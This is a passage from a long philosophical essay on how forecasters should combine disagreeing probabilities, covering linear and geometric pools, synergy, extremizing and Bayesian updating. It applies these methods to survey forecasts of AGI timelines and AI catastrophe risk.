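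This seems to describe the effect of a disagreement more accurately than a single number does. A forecaster could have a credence of 50% because a coin is fair or because she split the difference with someone who disagreed, but only in the second case does the number come from doubt about what the evidence supports.

### What a range costs

Forecasters lose a definite Brier score when they replace a number with a range. The score is calculated from one probability. Each probability between 1% and 20% would get a different score, and nothing in the range determines which one to use. Judges could score the midpoint, but then the forecaster might as well have reported it. They could instead reward ranges that include the outcome, counted as 0% or 100%, but the only range certain to include it is 0% to 100%, which is useless as a forecast.

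New evidence can also affect ranges in strange ways. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that a new finding is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The top of their range rises from 20% to about 33% and the bottom from 1% to about 2%, so the gap grows from 19 percentage points to about 31, although they agree completely about the finding (own arithmetic). A range that included every probability strictly between 0 and 100% would not change at all. In the dissertation *Imprecise probability in epistemology*, Elkin (2017) defends imprecise probabilities as a response to disagreement but admits that the approach has shortcomings in inductive reasoning. Del Rio also argues that counting the full range from 0 to 100% as suspension rules out comparisons of confidence that people can plainly make.

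Holding a range of probabilities can also leave a decision unsettled. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and a safety measure would prevent it for certain. Without the measure, the expected loss is 10 units at a probability of 1%, 100 at 10%, and 200 at 20%. A measure that costs 5 units is worth buying at all three probabilities, and one that costs 300 is worth buying at none of them. If the measure costs 50, Ana, at 20%, should buy it and Ben, at 1%, should not. It is also worth buying at 10%, which is close to their midpoint. Someone whose opinion is the whole range from 1% to 20% does not yet know whether to buy it (own arithmetic).

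Decision theorists have proposed extra rules for such cases. A cautious one is to act on whichever probability in the range makes your prospects worst. Here that is 20%, which leads to the same purchase as Ana's original forecast. Ben could reasonably complain that his opinion had made no difference. Another rule might favor him, but either way the range alone doesn't determine what to buy.

None of this justifies ignoring the risk, which would mean acting as if its probability were zero. Neither Ana nor Ben thinks it is. Even Ben, who is 99% confident there will be no catastrophe, should buy the measure that costs 5 units, much as people insure houses they believe will never burn down. Someone who suspends judgment has no better reason than Ben to refuse to buy it.

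### Uncertainty about dates

A single probability for a yes-or-no question leaves little room to express doubt. If Ana reports 10.5%, nobody can tell whether she reached it by compromise or from a long record of similar cases. A forecaster predicting when something will happen can express doubt more easily, by spreading her probability over many years.

Suppose one forecaster puts 80% on AGI arriving between 2028 and 2032 and nothing on the 2040s and 2050s, while a peer puts 80% on those two decades and nothing on 2028 to 2032. If they give the two forecasts equal weight, each period gets 40%, and the remaining 20% goes to other dates (own arithmetic). The combined distribution is much wider than either original. Individual forecasters can have wide distributions too. In 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting advanced AI soon, gave an 80% range from 2027 to sometime after 2050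 for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A wide distribution is a modest response to disagreement, but it still commits the forecaster to exact probabilities. Suppose Ana gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2030, 40% before 2035, 65% before 2050, and 90% before 2100. This implies a 25% chance that it arrives from 2035 to 2049 and a 10% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. If 2035 comes without AGI and she has learned nothing else relevant, she should put the chance of its arriving before 2050 at about 42% (own arithmetic). Others can score or bet against each of these exact probabilities, so even a distribution that covers many years differs from an imprecise probability.

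It also affects what she should prepare for. She gives a one-in-ten chance to AGI arriving before 2030, so she can't plan only for a late arrival just because that is more convenient. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that AGI won't have arrived by 2050, so she can't dismiss work that will pay off only after then. If she waited until the date became clear, she would do nothing to prepare for the early dates.

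A wider distribution isn't always more modest, however. Widening it moves probability toward very early and very late dates, and that needs as much support as any other forecast. If two peers both give AGI less than a 1% chance of arriving before 2028, a compromise that gives it 5% contradicts something they agree on, just as a forecast of 50% would in the dispute between Ana and Ben.

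## How should forecasters combine their probabilities?

If Ana and Ben want one probability instead of a range, they need a formula. The two most common are the linear pool, which averages their probabilities, and the geometric pool, which takes the geometric mean of their odds.

The linear pool of two equally weighted probabilities, p and q, is (p + q) / 2. Ana's 20% and Ben's 1% give 10.5%.

The odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Ana's odds on a catastrophe are 1 to 4 (0.2 divided by 0.8), and Ben's are 1 to 99. The geometric pool multiplies the two odds, takes the square root, and converts the result back into a probability:

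- pooled odds = √[p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q)] = √(1/4 × 1/99) ≈ 1/19.9
- pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds) ≈ 4.8% (own arithmetic)

Both formulas extend to larger groups and unequal weights. The linear pool multiplies each person's probability by that person's weight and adds the results. The geometric pool raises each person's odds to the power of that person's weight and multiplies the results. In both cases the weights add up to 1.

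The advice to "split the difference" is therefore incomplete, because both formulas do so. Under the linear pool, Ana and Ben each move 9.5 percentage points, which nearly halves her forecast and makes his more than ten times as high. Under the geometric pool, her odds fall by a factor of about five and his rise by the same factor. The choice of formula can affect what they do. The safety measure in the earlier example, which costs 50 units and prevents a loss of 1,000, is worth buying at the linear pool's 10.5% but not at the geometric pool's 4.8% (own arithmetic).

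Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) argue in *Updating on the Credences of Others* that giving equal weight requires only that the result not depend on who held which opinion, a condition both pools meet. They suspect that philosophers came to equate equal weight with averaging because so many of their examples involve opinions equally far from 50% on opposite sides, where every even-handed rule gives 50%.

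### The order problem

Suppose a new finding is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and Ana and Ben agree about that. If they update on the finding first, Ana goes from 20% to 50% and Ben from 1% to about 3.9%, and their average is about 26.9%. If they average first, they start from 10.5% and update to about 31.9%. The geometric pool gives about 16.7% in either order, because multiplying both forecasters' odds by four also multiplies the pooled odds by four (own arithmetic).

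Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What is the “Equal Weight View”?*, use this problem to argue against interpreting the equal weight view as averaging. In their example, two peers have opinions about two claims, A and B. One gives 10% to both being true, 20% to A alone, 30% to B alone and 40% to neither. The other gives 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%. If they learn that A is true and then average, they end up about 51% confident of B. If they average and then learn that A is true, they end up about 59% confident. Averaging also leads them both to consider A evidence for B, although each initially considered it slight evidence against B.

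They then try looser rules, which require peers only to end up near the midpoint. In this example, such a rule has to let peers end up more than 6.25 percentage points from the midpoint, and in other examples more than 10. Peers who follow it can either adopt the same probability, which sometimes requires one of them to move further than the other, or move equal distances and remain slightly apart. Either choice gives up something that "equal weight" seemed to promise.

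Easwaran and colleagues list Alastair Wilson (2010) among those who pointed out the order problem, and they note that he also takes Elga to be committed to averaging. But the rule Elga states does not have this problem. Under that rule, Ana adopts the probability she would have given a catastrophe, supposing that she and Ben would make these forecasts. She therefore treats Ben's forecast as one more fact to learn, and a Bayesian who learns two facts reaches the same probability in either order. So the order problem is an objection to averaging as a general rule, and to the equal weight view only if that view requires averaging.

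It is disputed whether averaging could still be a good approximation. In *What the "Equal Weight View" is*, McCutcheon (2019) cites a result by the statisticians Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera. It implies that, apart from trivial cases, someone who defers to a peer's opinions just as she defers to her own and always splits the difference is liable to hold opinions that don't fit together over time. He adds that Bayesian updating comes close to splitting the difference in some special situations, and rejects Jehle and Fitelson's argument against it.

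The gap between 26.9% and 31.9% arises because the two methods weight Ana and Ben differently. Suppose the finding had a 40% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. Ana's forecast then implied a 16% chance of the finding and Ben's implied 10.3%, so she predicted it better. Averaging first and then updating in effect raises Ana's weight from 50% to about 61%, while updating first and then averaging keeps both weights at 50% (own arithmetic). It seems reasonable that a forecaster should gain a little weight when she predicts something better than her peer. Ana and Ben can therefore go on averaging without contradicting themselves, provided they adjust the weights as evidence comes in, but they then give each other equal weight only at the start.

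When a forecaster averages with several peers one at a time, the result also depends on the order. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, a forecaster at 30% has peers at 50% and 80%. If she averages with the 50% peer first, she ends up at 60%. The reverse order gives 52.5%, and averaging all three forecasts at once gives 53.3%. Cohen recommends averaging over everyone met so far, but then the forecaster has to remember how many people have already influenced each of her opinions. The geometric pool's result also depends on order when people apply it to one pair at a time.

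### What averaging has in its favor

Averaging is exactly right when someone knows that either Ana's number or Ben's is the probability that the evidence supports, but has no idea which. She should then give a catastrophe the average of 20% and 1%, which is 10.5%. Conciliationists describe the dispute similarly, saying that at least one forecaster has misjudged the evidence and neither can tell who. The geometric pool suits a case where both have misjudged the evidence and the right answer probably lies between their numbers. If their errors tend to multiply the odds by some factor, the geometric mean of their odds is a better guess than the average of their percentages.

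The linear pool also gives the same answer however the forecasters divide up the question. Suppose Ana's 20% consists of 19% for AI systems escaping human control and 1% for people misusing them, while Ben's 1% consists of 0.1% and 0.9%. If they average each part and add the results, they get 10.5% again. If they apply the geometric pool to the three possibilities (loss of control, misuse and no catastrophe), the total chance of a catastrophe is about 2.5% instead of 4.8% (own arithmetic). Forecasters who use the geometric pool therefore have to agree on a list of possibilities first, and it may not be obvious which list is right. Easwaran and colleagues report that the statistician Kevin McConway and the mathematician Carl Wagner independently proved that weighted averages are the only rules for which the pooled probability of a claim depends solely on the forecasters' probabilities for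 that claim.

But they consider this a fault. Suppose you and a peer watch a race between three horses from different parts of the track. You each give horse A one chance in three, horse B nearly two in three, and horse C almost none. Each of you now has a second witness who favored B over C, so you should both become more confident that B won. C has almost no probability left to lose, so B's gain has to come almost entirely from A, even though you agreed exactly about A. Averaging would leave all three probabilities unchanged.

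Averaging has a practical advantage as well, since the linear pool's Brier score is never worse than the average of the forecasters' own scores.

### When agreement should raise confidence

Neither pool can produce a probability outside the range of the original forecasts. But Christensen argued that near-agreement with a peer can be a reason to become more confident. In another of his examples, a doctor who has allowed for the chance of miscalculating is 97% confident that a drug dose is correct, and an equally qualified colleague independently reaches 96% for the same dose. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, but the colleague's opinion should raise it.

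Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy, and they explain it with Bayes' theorem. If a colleague is more likely to report 96% when the dose is right than when it is wrong, then her report is evidence that the dose is right. That holds however confident the doctor was already. They propose a simple rule, which they call Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". It multiplies the odds without taking a root afterwards:

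- combined probability = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

For the two doctors, this gives about 99.87%. Because numbers can be multiplied in any order, the method also avoids both versions of the order problem described above, at least when the new evidence bears directly on the possibilities being forecast.

Under this rule, a report of 50% is neutral, and anything lower counts against the claim. Applied to Ana and Ben, the rule would give a catastrophe a probability of about 0.25%, a quarter of even Ben's forecast (own arithmetic). That would be absurd, because Ana's 20% may result from evidence that made her much more worried than she used to be, and the rule would treat it as a reason for Ben to worry less.

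The rule would not suit Ana and Ben even if 50% were a sensible starting point, because it assumes that each person contributes independent evidence, and Ben has none to add to Ana's. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) makes this assumption especially clear for opinions about objective chances, where multiplying the odds in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own.

### A shared prior and separate evidence

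Easwaran and colleagues have a version of their rule for forecasters who start from the same odds. The forecasters multiply their current odds together and then divide by the starting odds, so that the starting odds count only once.

Suppose two forecasters both began by giving an AI catastrophe a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. One then studied accidents with existing AI systems, and the other studied how governments have handled dangerous technologies. Each arrived at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Each body of evidence therefore multiplied the odds by 4.75. If the two are independent, apart from what both show about a catastrophe, then together they multiply the odds by 4.75 twice:

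- combined odds = 1/19 × 4.75 × 4.75 ≈ 1.19
- combined probability ≈ 54% (own arithmetic)

So two people who each consider a catastrophe unlikely can have evidence that, combined, makes it more likely than not. If they had both read the same studies, applying the second factor of 4.75 would count the same evidence twice, so the correct answer would stay at 20%. Both pools give 20% in either case, which is right when the evidence is the same and far too low when it is separate.

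In most real cases, forecasters' evidence partly overlaps. Easwaran and colleagues suggest giving each person less weight when their opinions partly depend on one another. If five peers count as three independent ones, for example, each gets a weight of three-fifths. If the two forecasters above count as one and a half independent ones, the combined probability is about 35% (own arithmetic). But someone still has to judge how much the evidence overlaps, and the answer can range from 20% to 54% depending on that judgment.

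The doctor could reasonably become more confident even though she and her colleague presumably knew the same facts about the patient, because her 3% doubt was mostly about her own arithmetic and her colleague's answer helped remove it. Two meteorologists who each give rain a 70% chance from the same data are mostly in doubt about the weather. Their agreement is a reason to be surer that the data support 70%, but not a reason to raise it to 80%. Easwaran and colleagues likewise accept that their rule's synergy can be inappropriate when people are estimating chances. If Ana and Ben had both said 20%, most of their remaining doubt would have been about the outcome, as it is for the meteorologists.

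Forecasters can also agree because a question is easy, not because they are good at forecasting. In *When AI Advisors Agree*, Ramdowar (2026) studied forecasts of 232 asset prices by seven AI "advisors", all running on Google's Gemini models with different instructions. Their average forecast missed the actual return by about 10 percentage points where they agreed most and by about 21 where they agreed least. But predicting that no price would change gave almost the same errors in both groups. The advisors agreed about assets whose prices didn't move much, and their agreement was not a sign that they had forecast those prices well. The result is suggestive at most, because Ramdowar works for the company that runs the system and the four forecasting periods overlapped.

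### Extremizing

Some forecasters "extremize" a pooled probability, meaning they push it further from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. If two people each give an event an 80% chance, the pooled odds are 4 to 1. Raising them to the power of 1.5 gives 8 to 1, or about 89%, and squaring them gives 16 to 1, or about 94%.

This is reasonable for the same reason synergy is. Each forecaster knows something the others don't, and each has held back because of what she doesn't know. A pool that stays within the range of their forecasts leaves them as cautious as they were alone. If both people in the example started from 50% and had completely separate evidence, the correct combined forecast would be 94%. If they had the same evidence, it would be 80%. A power between 1 and 2 allows for evidence that partly overlaps.

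Extremizing away from 50% only makes sense, though, if the forecasters started near 50%. For the two who went from 5% to 20% on separate evidence, extremizing with a power of 2 would lower the pooled forecast from 20% to about 6%, when their evidence together supports 54% (own arithmetic). Both had moved up, so they should extremize upward, away from their shared starting point of 5%. This matters for AI catastrophe and other events that most people consider unlikely, because a forecast well below 50% may still reflect alarming evidence.

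Ana and Ben have no good reason to extremize, because they have the same evidence and so neither gave a less extreme forecast for lack of something the other knows. Extremizing anyway, by raising the odds to the power of 1.5, would cut their geometric pool from 4.8% to about 1.1% (own arithmetic).

### People who are almost certain

Suppose Ben had said one in a million instead of 1%. The linear pool would fall only from 10.5% to 10%, and would still be 10% if he had said zero. The geometric pool would fall from 4.8% to 0.05%, and to zero if he had said zero, whatever Ana thought (own arithmetic). So the linear pool barely changes when a forecaster goes from doubtful to certain, while the geometric pool lets one very confident person overrule everyone else. Multiplying the odds has the same weakness, and Easwaran and colleagues note that it gives no answer if one person says 0% and another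 says 100%.

Mulligan (2026), in *The Rational Response to Excessive Confidence*, argues that existing conciliatory rules go wrong in cases like this, where other people are sure or almost sure that they are right. He defends a Bayesian version of conciliationism, which he argues solves this problem and can also handle several people at once, degrees of competence, opinions that depend on one another, and other details of the disagreement.

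A Bayesian approach can do these things. Ana considers how often forecasters like Ben call an event practically impossible when it happens and when it doesn't, instead of putting his number into a formula. Suppose she thinks they do so in 40% of the cases where the event doesn't happen and in 10% of the cases where it does. She then divides her odds by four, which lowers her probability from 20% to about 5.9%. It makes little difference whether Ben says one in a million or one in a billion, unless she thinks that people who say one in a billion are more reliable.

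If Ben were less competent, the two percentages would be closer together, and Ana would move less. If they were 40% and 30%, she would go down only to about 15.8%. If a third forecaster, as reliable as Ben, independently called a catastrophe practically impossible too, Ana should go down to about 1.5%. But if the third forecaster only repeated what Ben said, Ana should stay at 5.9% (own arithmetic).

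This approach is close to Elga's rule and seems to be the right standard. Easwaran and colleagues accept that standard and offer their own rule only as a shortcut for people who can't apply it. To apply it, Ana would need an opinion in advance about what everyone she might meet would say in every case. Even with two claims and two peers who report probabilities in steps of 10%, she would have to consider over 300,000 combinations. She might have no such opinions about someone she had just met. As with Elga's rule, she also has no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate figures like the 40% and 10% above. To use a Bayesian formula, Ana must state her assumptions about Ben, which is useful, but the formula can't show whether they are correct.

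### Combining forecasts of dates

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are harder to combine, because each forecaster has a probability for every year. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Another gives it 10% by 2030, 30% by 2040 and 50% by 2050. Their medians, the years by which each gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, are 2030 and 2050.

If the forecasters average their probabilities for each date, they get a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, it reaches 50% near 2037. If they average their medians instead, they get 2040 (own arithmetic). The three-year difference comes only from the averaging method.

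A more serious problem with averaging the medians is that it can give a date nobody believes in. Suppose one forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive between 2029 and 2031, and another is certain that it will arrive between 2049 and 2051. The average of their medians is 2040, a year in which both are certain it won't arrive. This is the same mistake as settling on $44 in the restaurant. Averaging the whole distributions gives each three-year window a 50% chance, which at least represents what the two forecasters think. Averaging medians also fails for someone who gives AGI only a 40% chance of ever arriving, because she has no median date, but her probabilities for each year can still be combined with other people's in the usual way.

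The geometric pool needs more care with dates, because its answer can depend on how you divide them up. Easwaran and colleagues give a simple example of what can go wrong. You have no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice tells you that it is either April 8 or April 9, with a 50% chance of each. If you treat "Is it April 8?" as a yes-or-no question and multiply your odds by hers, her 50% has no effect, and you stay at 1 in 365. If you use all 365 days together, you correctly end up at 50%. For the two forecasters above, the geometric pool gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 if they consider only whether it arrives by then, but 29% if they divide the future into three periods: up to 2030, 2030 to 2040, and later or never (own arithmetic).

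With dates, the order problem arises even without a new discovery, because the passing of time is itself evidence. Suppose 2030 ends without AGI. The first forecaster, who had given it a 50% chance of arriving by then, now gives it an 80% chance of arriving by 2040, and the second gives it about 22%. If they average these new forecasts, they get about 51%. If they had averaged at the beginning and then updated the average, they would get about 43%. This figure is lower because updating the average reduces the first forecaster's weight from 50% to about 36%, since she had put much more probability on an arrival that didn't happen. The geometric pool, applied to the three periods, gives about 52% whether they combine before or after 2030, so it never reduces her weight for the early forecast (own arithmetic). Forecasters who average AGI dates again every year with equal weights make a similar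 mistake, since the people who expected it soonest keep their full influence however many of their dates have passed.

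## Are the people who forecast AI timelines and AI risk one another's peers?

Any formula for combining forecasts needs weights, and equal weights make sense only for peers who are answering the same question. Published forecasts about AI differ widely, partly because the forecasters answered different questions. Even when the questions match, it is hard to tell whether the forecasters are peers.

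### Where the forecasts stand

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, mostly on geopolitical questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts the panel made from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

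The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century, as does the experts' 75% point of 2065. Someone who held exactly these median views would therefore give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by about 2057 (own arithmetic).

In the latest survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, the researchers together gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date was 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in leading AI venues and analyzed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The group collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026.

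Other forecasters look for an earlier milestone. The AI Futures Project predicts when an "automated coder" will exist, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group moved its dates slightly earlier. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between October 1 and 9, 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them said AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years.

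Estimates of risk differ even more. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked its panel in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of the people alive die over a five-year period. The median expert gave a 2% chance if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3%. Individual estimates range much more widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who considers it effectively zero.

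### Different questions

A forecaster could expect an automated coder in 2028 and AGI in the institute's sense in 2050 without contradicting herself, because the coder has to excel at one kind of work, while the institute's AGI has to excel at all non-physical work, and do it cheaply. Two people who each give one of those forecasts may therefore not disagree, and the average of their dates, 2039, would not be a forecast of either event. Similarly, the researchers who said that AGI exists were responding to a weaker definition, under which AGI is a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

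"Catastrophe" has just as many meanings. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts, run from MIT, judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The panel counted as a catastrophe anything that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The institute's threshold is the death of 10% of humanity, or around 800 million people (own arithmetic). So its experts could put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 1%, even with rapid progress, without disputing the MIT panel's figures.

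Some forecasts also come with conditions that are easy to drop. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two high estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who agreed with that figure but saw an even chance of regulation that would remove the danger would forecast 35% overall (own arithmetic).

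Conditional forecasts can also show where a disagreement lies. Suppose two forecasters both accept the institute's medians of 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, and ignore anything in between. If one gives rapid progress a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%, their overall forecasts are 9.2% and 2.8% (own arithmetic). They agree about how dangerous each kind of progress would be, so they should compare their evidence about the pace of AI before averaging their forecasts. If Ana and Ben accepted those medians, a dispute about pace could not explain their whole disagreement, because Ana's 20% and Ben's 1% both lie outside the range from 2% to 10%.

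Even the institute's careful wording has misled readers. It asked forecasters what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid progress) as the best match for what had happened. Suppose a forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. She should answer 25% for "rapid", although she gives rapid progress no chance. According to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its presentation after critics pointed out the confusion. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) argues that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI, though the institute calls the AI in that scenario merely a capable assistant to human workers. If the criticism is right, the 2% figure is not a forecast for a world in which AI stalls.

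### How much the wording matters

Researchers can give very different answers to questions that seem to mean the same thing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers. The team randomly gave half of them fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. It gave the other half fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probabilities. The researchers who named years gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 17 years, while for those who named probabilities the chance reached 50% after 34 years.

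Because the team assigned the questions at random, the two halves presumably held much the same opinions. The 17-year gap came from the questions. Two researchers, one from each half, might compare dates and think they seriously disagreed, even though they would have given similar answers to the same question.

An even larger gap appeared when the team asked about occupations instead of tasks. The researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. Since an occupation seems to consist of tasks, the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they aren't. Respondents may have considered physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or may have included the time employers would take to adopt the machines. Thinking about particular jobs first, such as surgeon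 and truck driver, may also have made full automation seem further away. In the latest survey the gap was still 56 years.

Wording also affects estimates of risk. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A different group was asked whether human inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome, and its median respondent said 10%. Losing control is only one way AI advances could do this, so the second outcome can't be more probable than the first. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen examples of the odds of rare events.

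Ana and Ben agreed on a definition before they compared forecasts, so their disagreement doesn't come from answering different questions. But each could still answer in several formats. If Ana said 20% when asked for a percentage and "one in fifty" after seeing the odds of some familiar disasters, she would have a reason to doubt her number before hearing Ben's.

Forecasters still disagree widely when they all answer the same question. In 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and domain experts estimated the chances of various disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and the median expert gave 12%. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later project whose participants were chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group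 gave an existential catastrophe a 20% chance, and the skeptics gave it 0.12%.

### Who has predicted AI better?

The most natural independent test of whether forecasters are peers is their track record. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and domain experts predicted how well the best AI models would do by June 2025 on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. The domain experts had given the actual results probabilities of only 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, respectively.

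This gives the experts an advantage, but a smaller one than three independent results would. Language models in general improved faster than the forecasters expected, which raised the scores on all three tests. Someone who underestimated this progress would therefore have missed all three results through a single mistake.

The test results also don't show that the experts were right about risk. They don't show whether the forecasters who best predicted AI progress gave higher or lower estimates of catastrophe. Even if those forecasters had given higher estimates, predicting test scores three years ahead is a different skill from predicting how governments and companies will handle dangerous AI over 75 years. Faster progress should raise a forecaster's estimate of the risk, but perhaps not by much. Given the institute's medians for slow and rapid progress, a forecaster who raised the chance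 of rapid progress from 5% to 25% would raise her forecast of catastrophe from 2.4% to 4% (own arithmetic), still far below 12%.

The experts have also made large mistakes. In 2023, the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematical manuscripts from one of its models. If mathematicians confirm that even a few meet that standard, the forecast will have been almost two decades too late. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes from recent test results that the institute's median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

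More recent forecasts show little difference between the groups. In April and May 2026, the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, and members of the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, the research organization METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, all three groups had probably guessed too low. The median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030, so superforecasters are no longer more cautious than experts on every question about AI progress.

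The two groups have also moved closer on how much AI will matter. The institute asked them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a 10-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap fell by about half (own arithmetic).

So on the pace of AI progress, it seems reasonable to treat the two groups as rough peers, perhaps giving the experts slightly more weight. But their records suggest that both underestimate how fast AI will progress. If so, the average of their dates will also be too late, because averaging can't correct an error that both groups share. Elga's rule can correct it, at least in principle, because it requires a forecaster to consider how such forecasts by people like these usually turn out.

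Neither group has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that specialists in other subjects have often forecast badly. Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but are generalists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that their accuracy persists over several years, but that evidence comes from geopolitical questions. The specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill may be roughly equal advantages, which would make the two groups peers in Elga's sense, but there is little evidence that they are.

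### When too much is in dispute

Ana may have a more basic reason to deny that Ben is her peer. Critics call the equal weight view spineless because thoughtful people disagree about almost every controversial question, and the view seems to require suspending judgment on all of them. Elga answers that in messy, real-world disputes, people rarely consider their opponents peers.

He imagines two friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also disagreed about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. One friend can set aside her reasoning about abortion and still think the other is wrong about most of these connected questions, so she will expect the other to be wrong about abortion too. If they disagreed about a multiplication problem instead,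 she could judge her friend's ability from training and past results without taking a position on anything else they dispute.

AI risk also consists of connected questions. Suppose that Ana and Ben reach their forecasts by multiplying three probabilities (an invented breakdown):

- AI outperforms people at nearly all work well before 2100: Ana 80%, Ben 40%.
- If so, its developers fail to make it reliably do what they intend: Ana 50%, Ben 12.5%.
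- If so, the failure becomes a catastrophe before anyone can stop it: Ana 50%, Ben 20%.

Multiplying these gives Ana's 20% and Ben's 1% (own arithmetic). Their answers differ by factors of 2, 4 and 2.5, or 20 in total. The last difference reflects a dispute about base rates. Ben starts from how rarely predictions of disaster have come true, while Ana thinks past technologies are poor guides to this one. If she sets aside only her final forecast, she can still say that Ben is wrong about the pace of progress, the difficulty of alignment and the relevance of the past, and is therefore unlikely to be right about catastrophe.

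Ben can say the same about Ana. If both may reason this way, anyone can dismiss a person who disagrees with them on enough connected questions, and the more Ben disagrees with Ana, the less she has to listen to him. This reasoning also looks like the bootstrapping that Elga himself calls absurd, except that it uses three disagreements instead of a hundred.

Elga considers a version of this objection, on which the friends should treat the whole cluster of questions as one large dispute and set aside their reasoning about all of it. He replies that each would then have too little left to judge the other's reliability, just as you couldn't say what you think of a film star if you had to set aside your belief that the Earth exists. Knowing that the other is good at mathematics or film criticism wouldn't help, since they would also disagree about which abilities make someone good at ethics. Elga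 concludes that, without the reasoning they set aside, there is no fact about how reliable each considers the other, so the equal weight view doesn't settle how they should respond.

This reply is weaker than it may seem. If the view implies nothing about the larger dispute, it doesn't require Ana to give up her forecast, but it doesn't entitle her to keep it either. She then has little reason to revise it under the version of the independence principle that Christensen prefers, but she has to revise it under the stricter version.

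Elga also denies that people should listen only to those who already agree with them. He thinks they should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind, and few people follow their side on every question. When two people share much of their outlook and differ only on some closely linked issues, he thinks each should give the other's opinion significant weight. How much weight AI forecasters should give one another's opinions therefore depends partly on how deep their disagreement goes.

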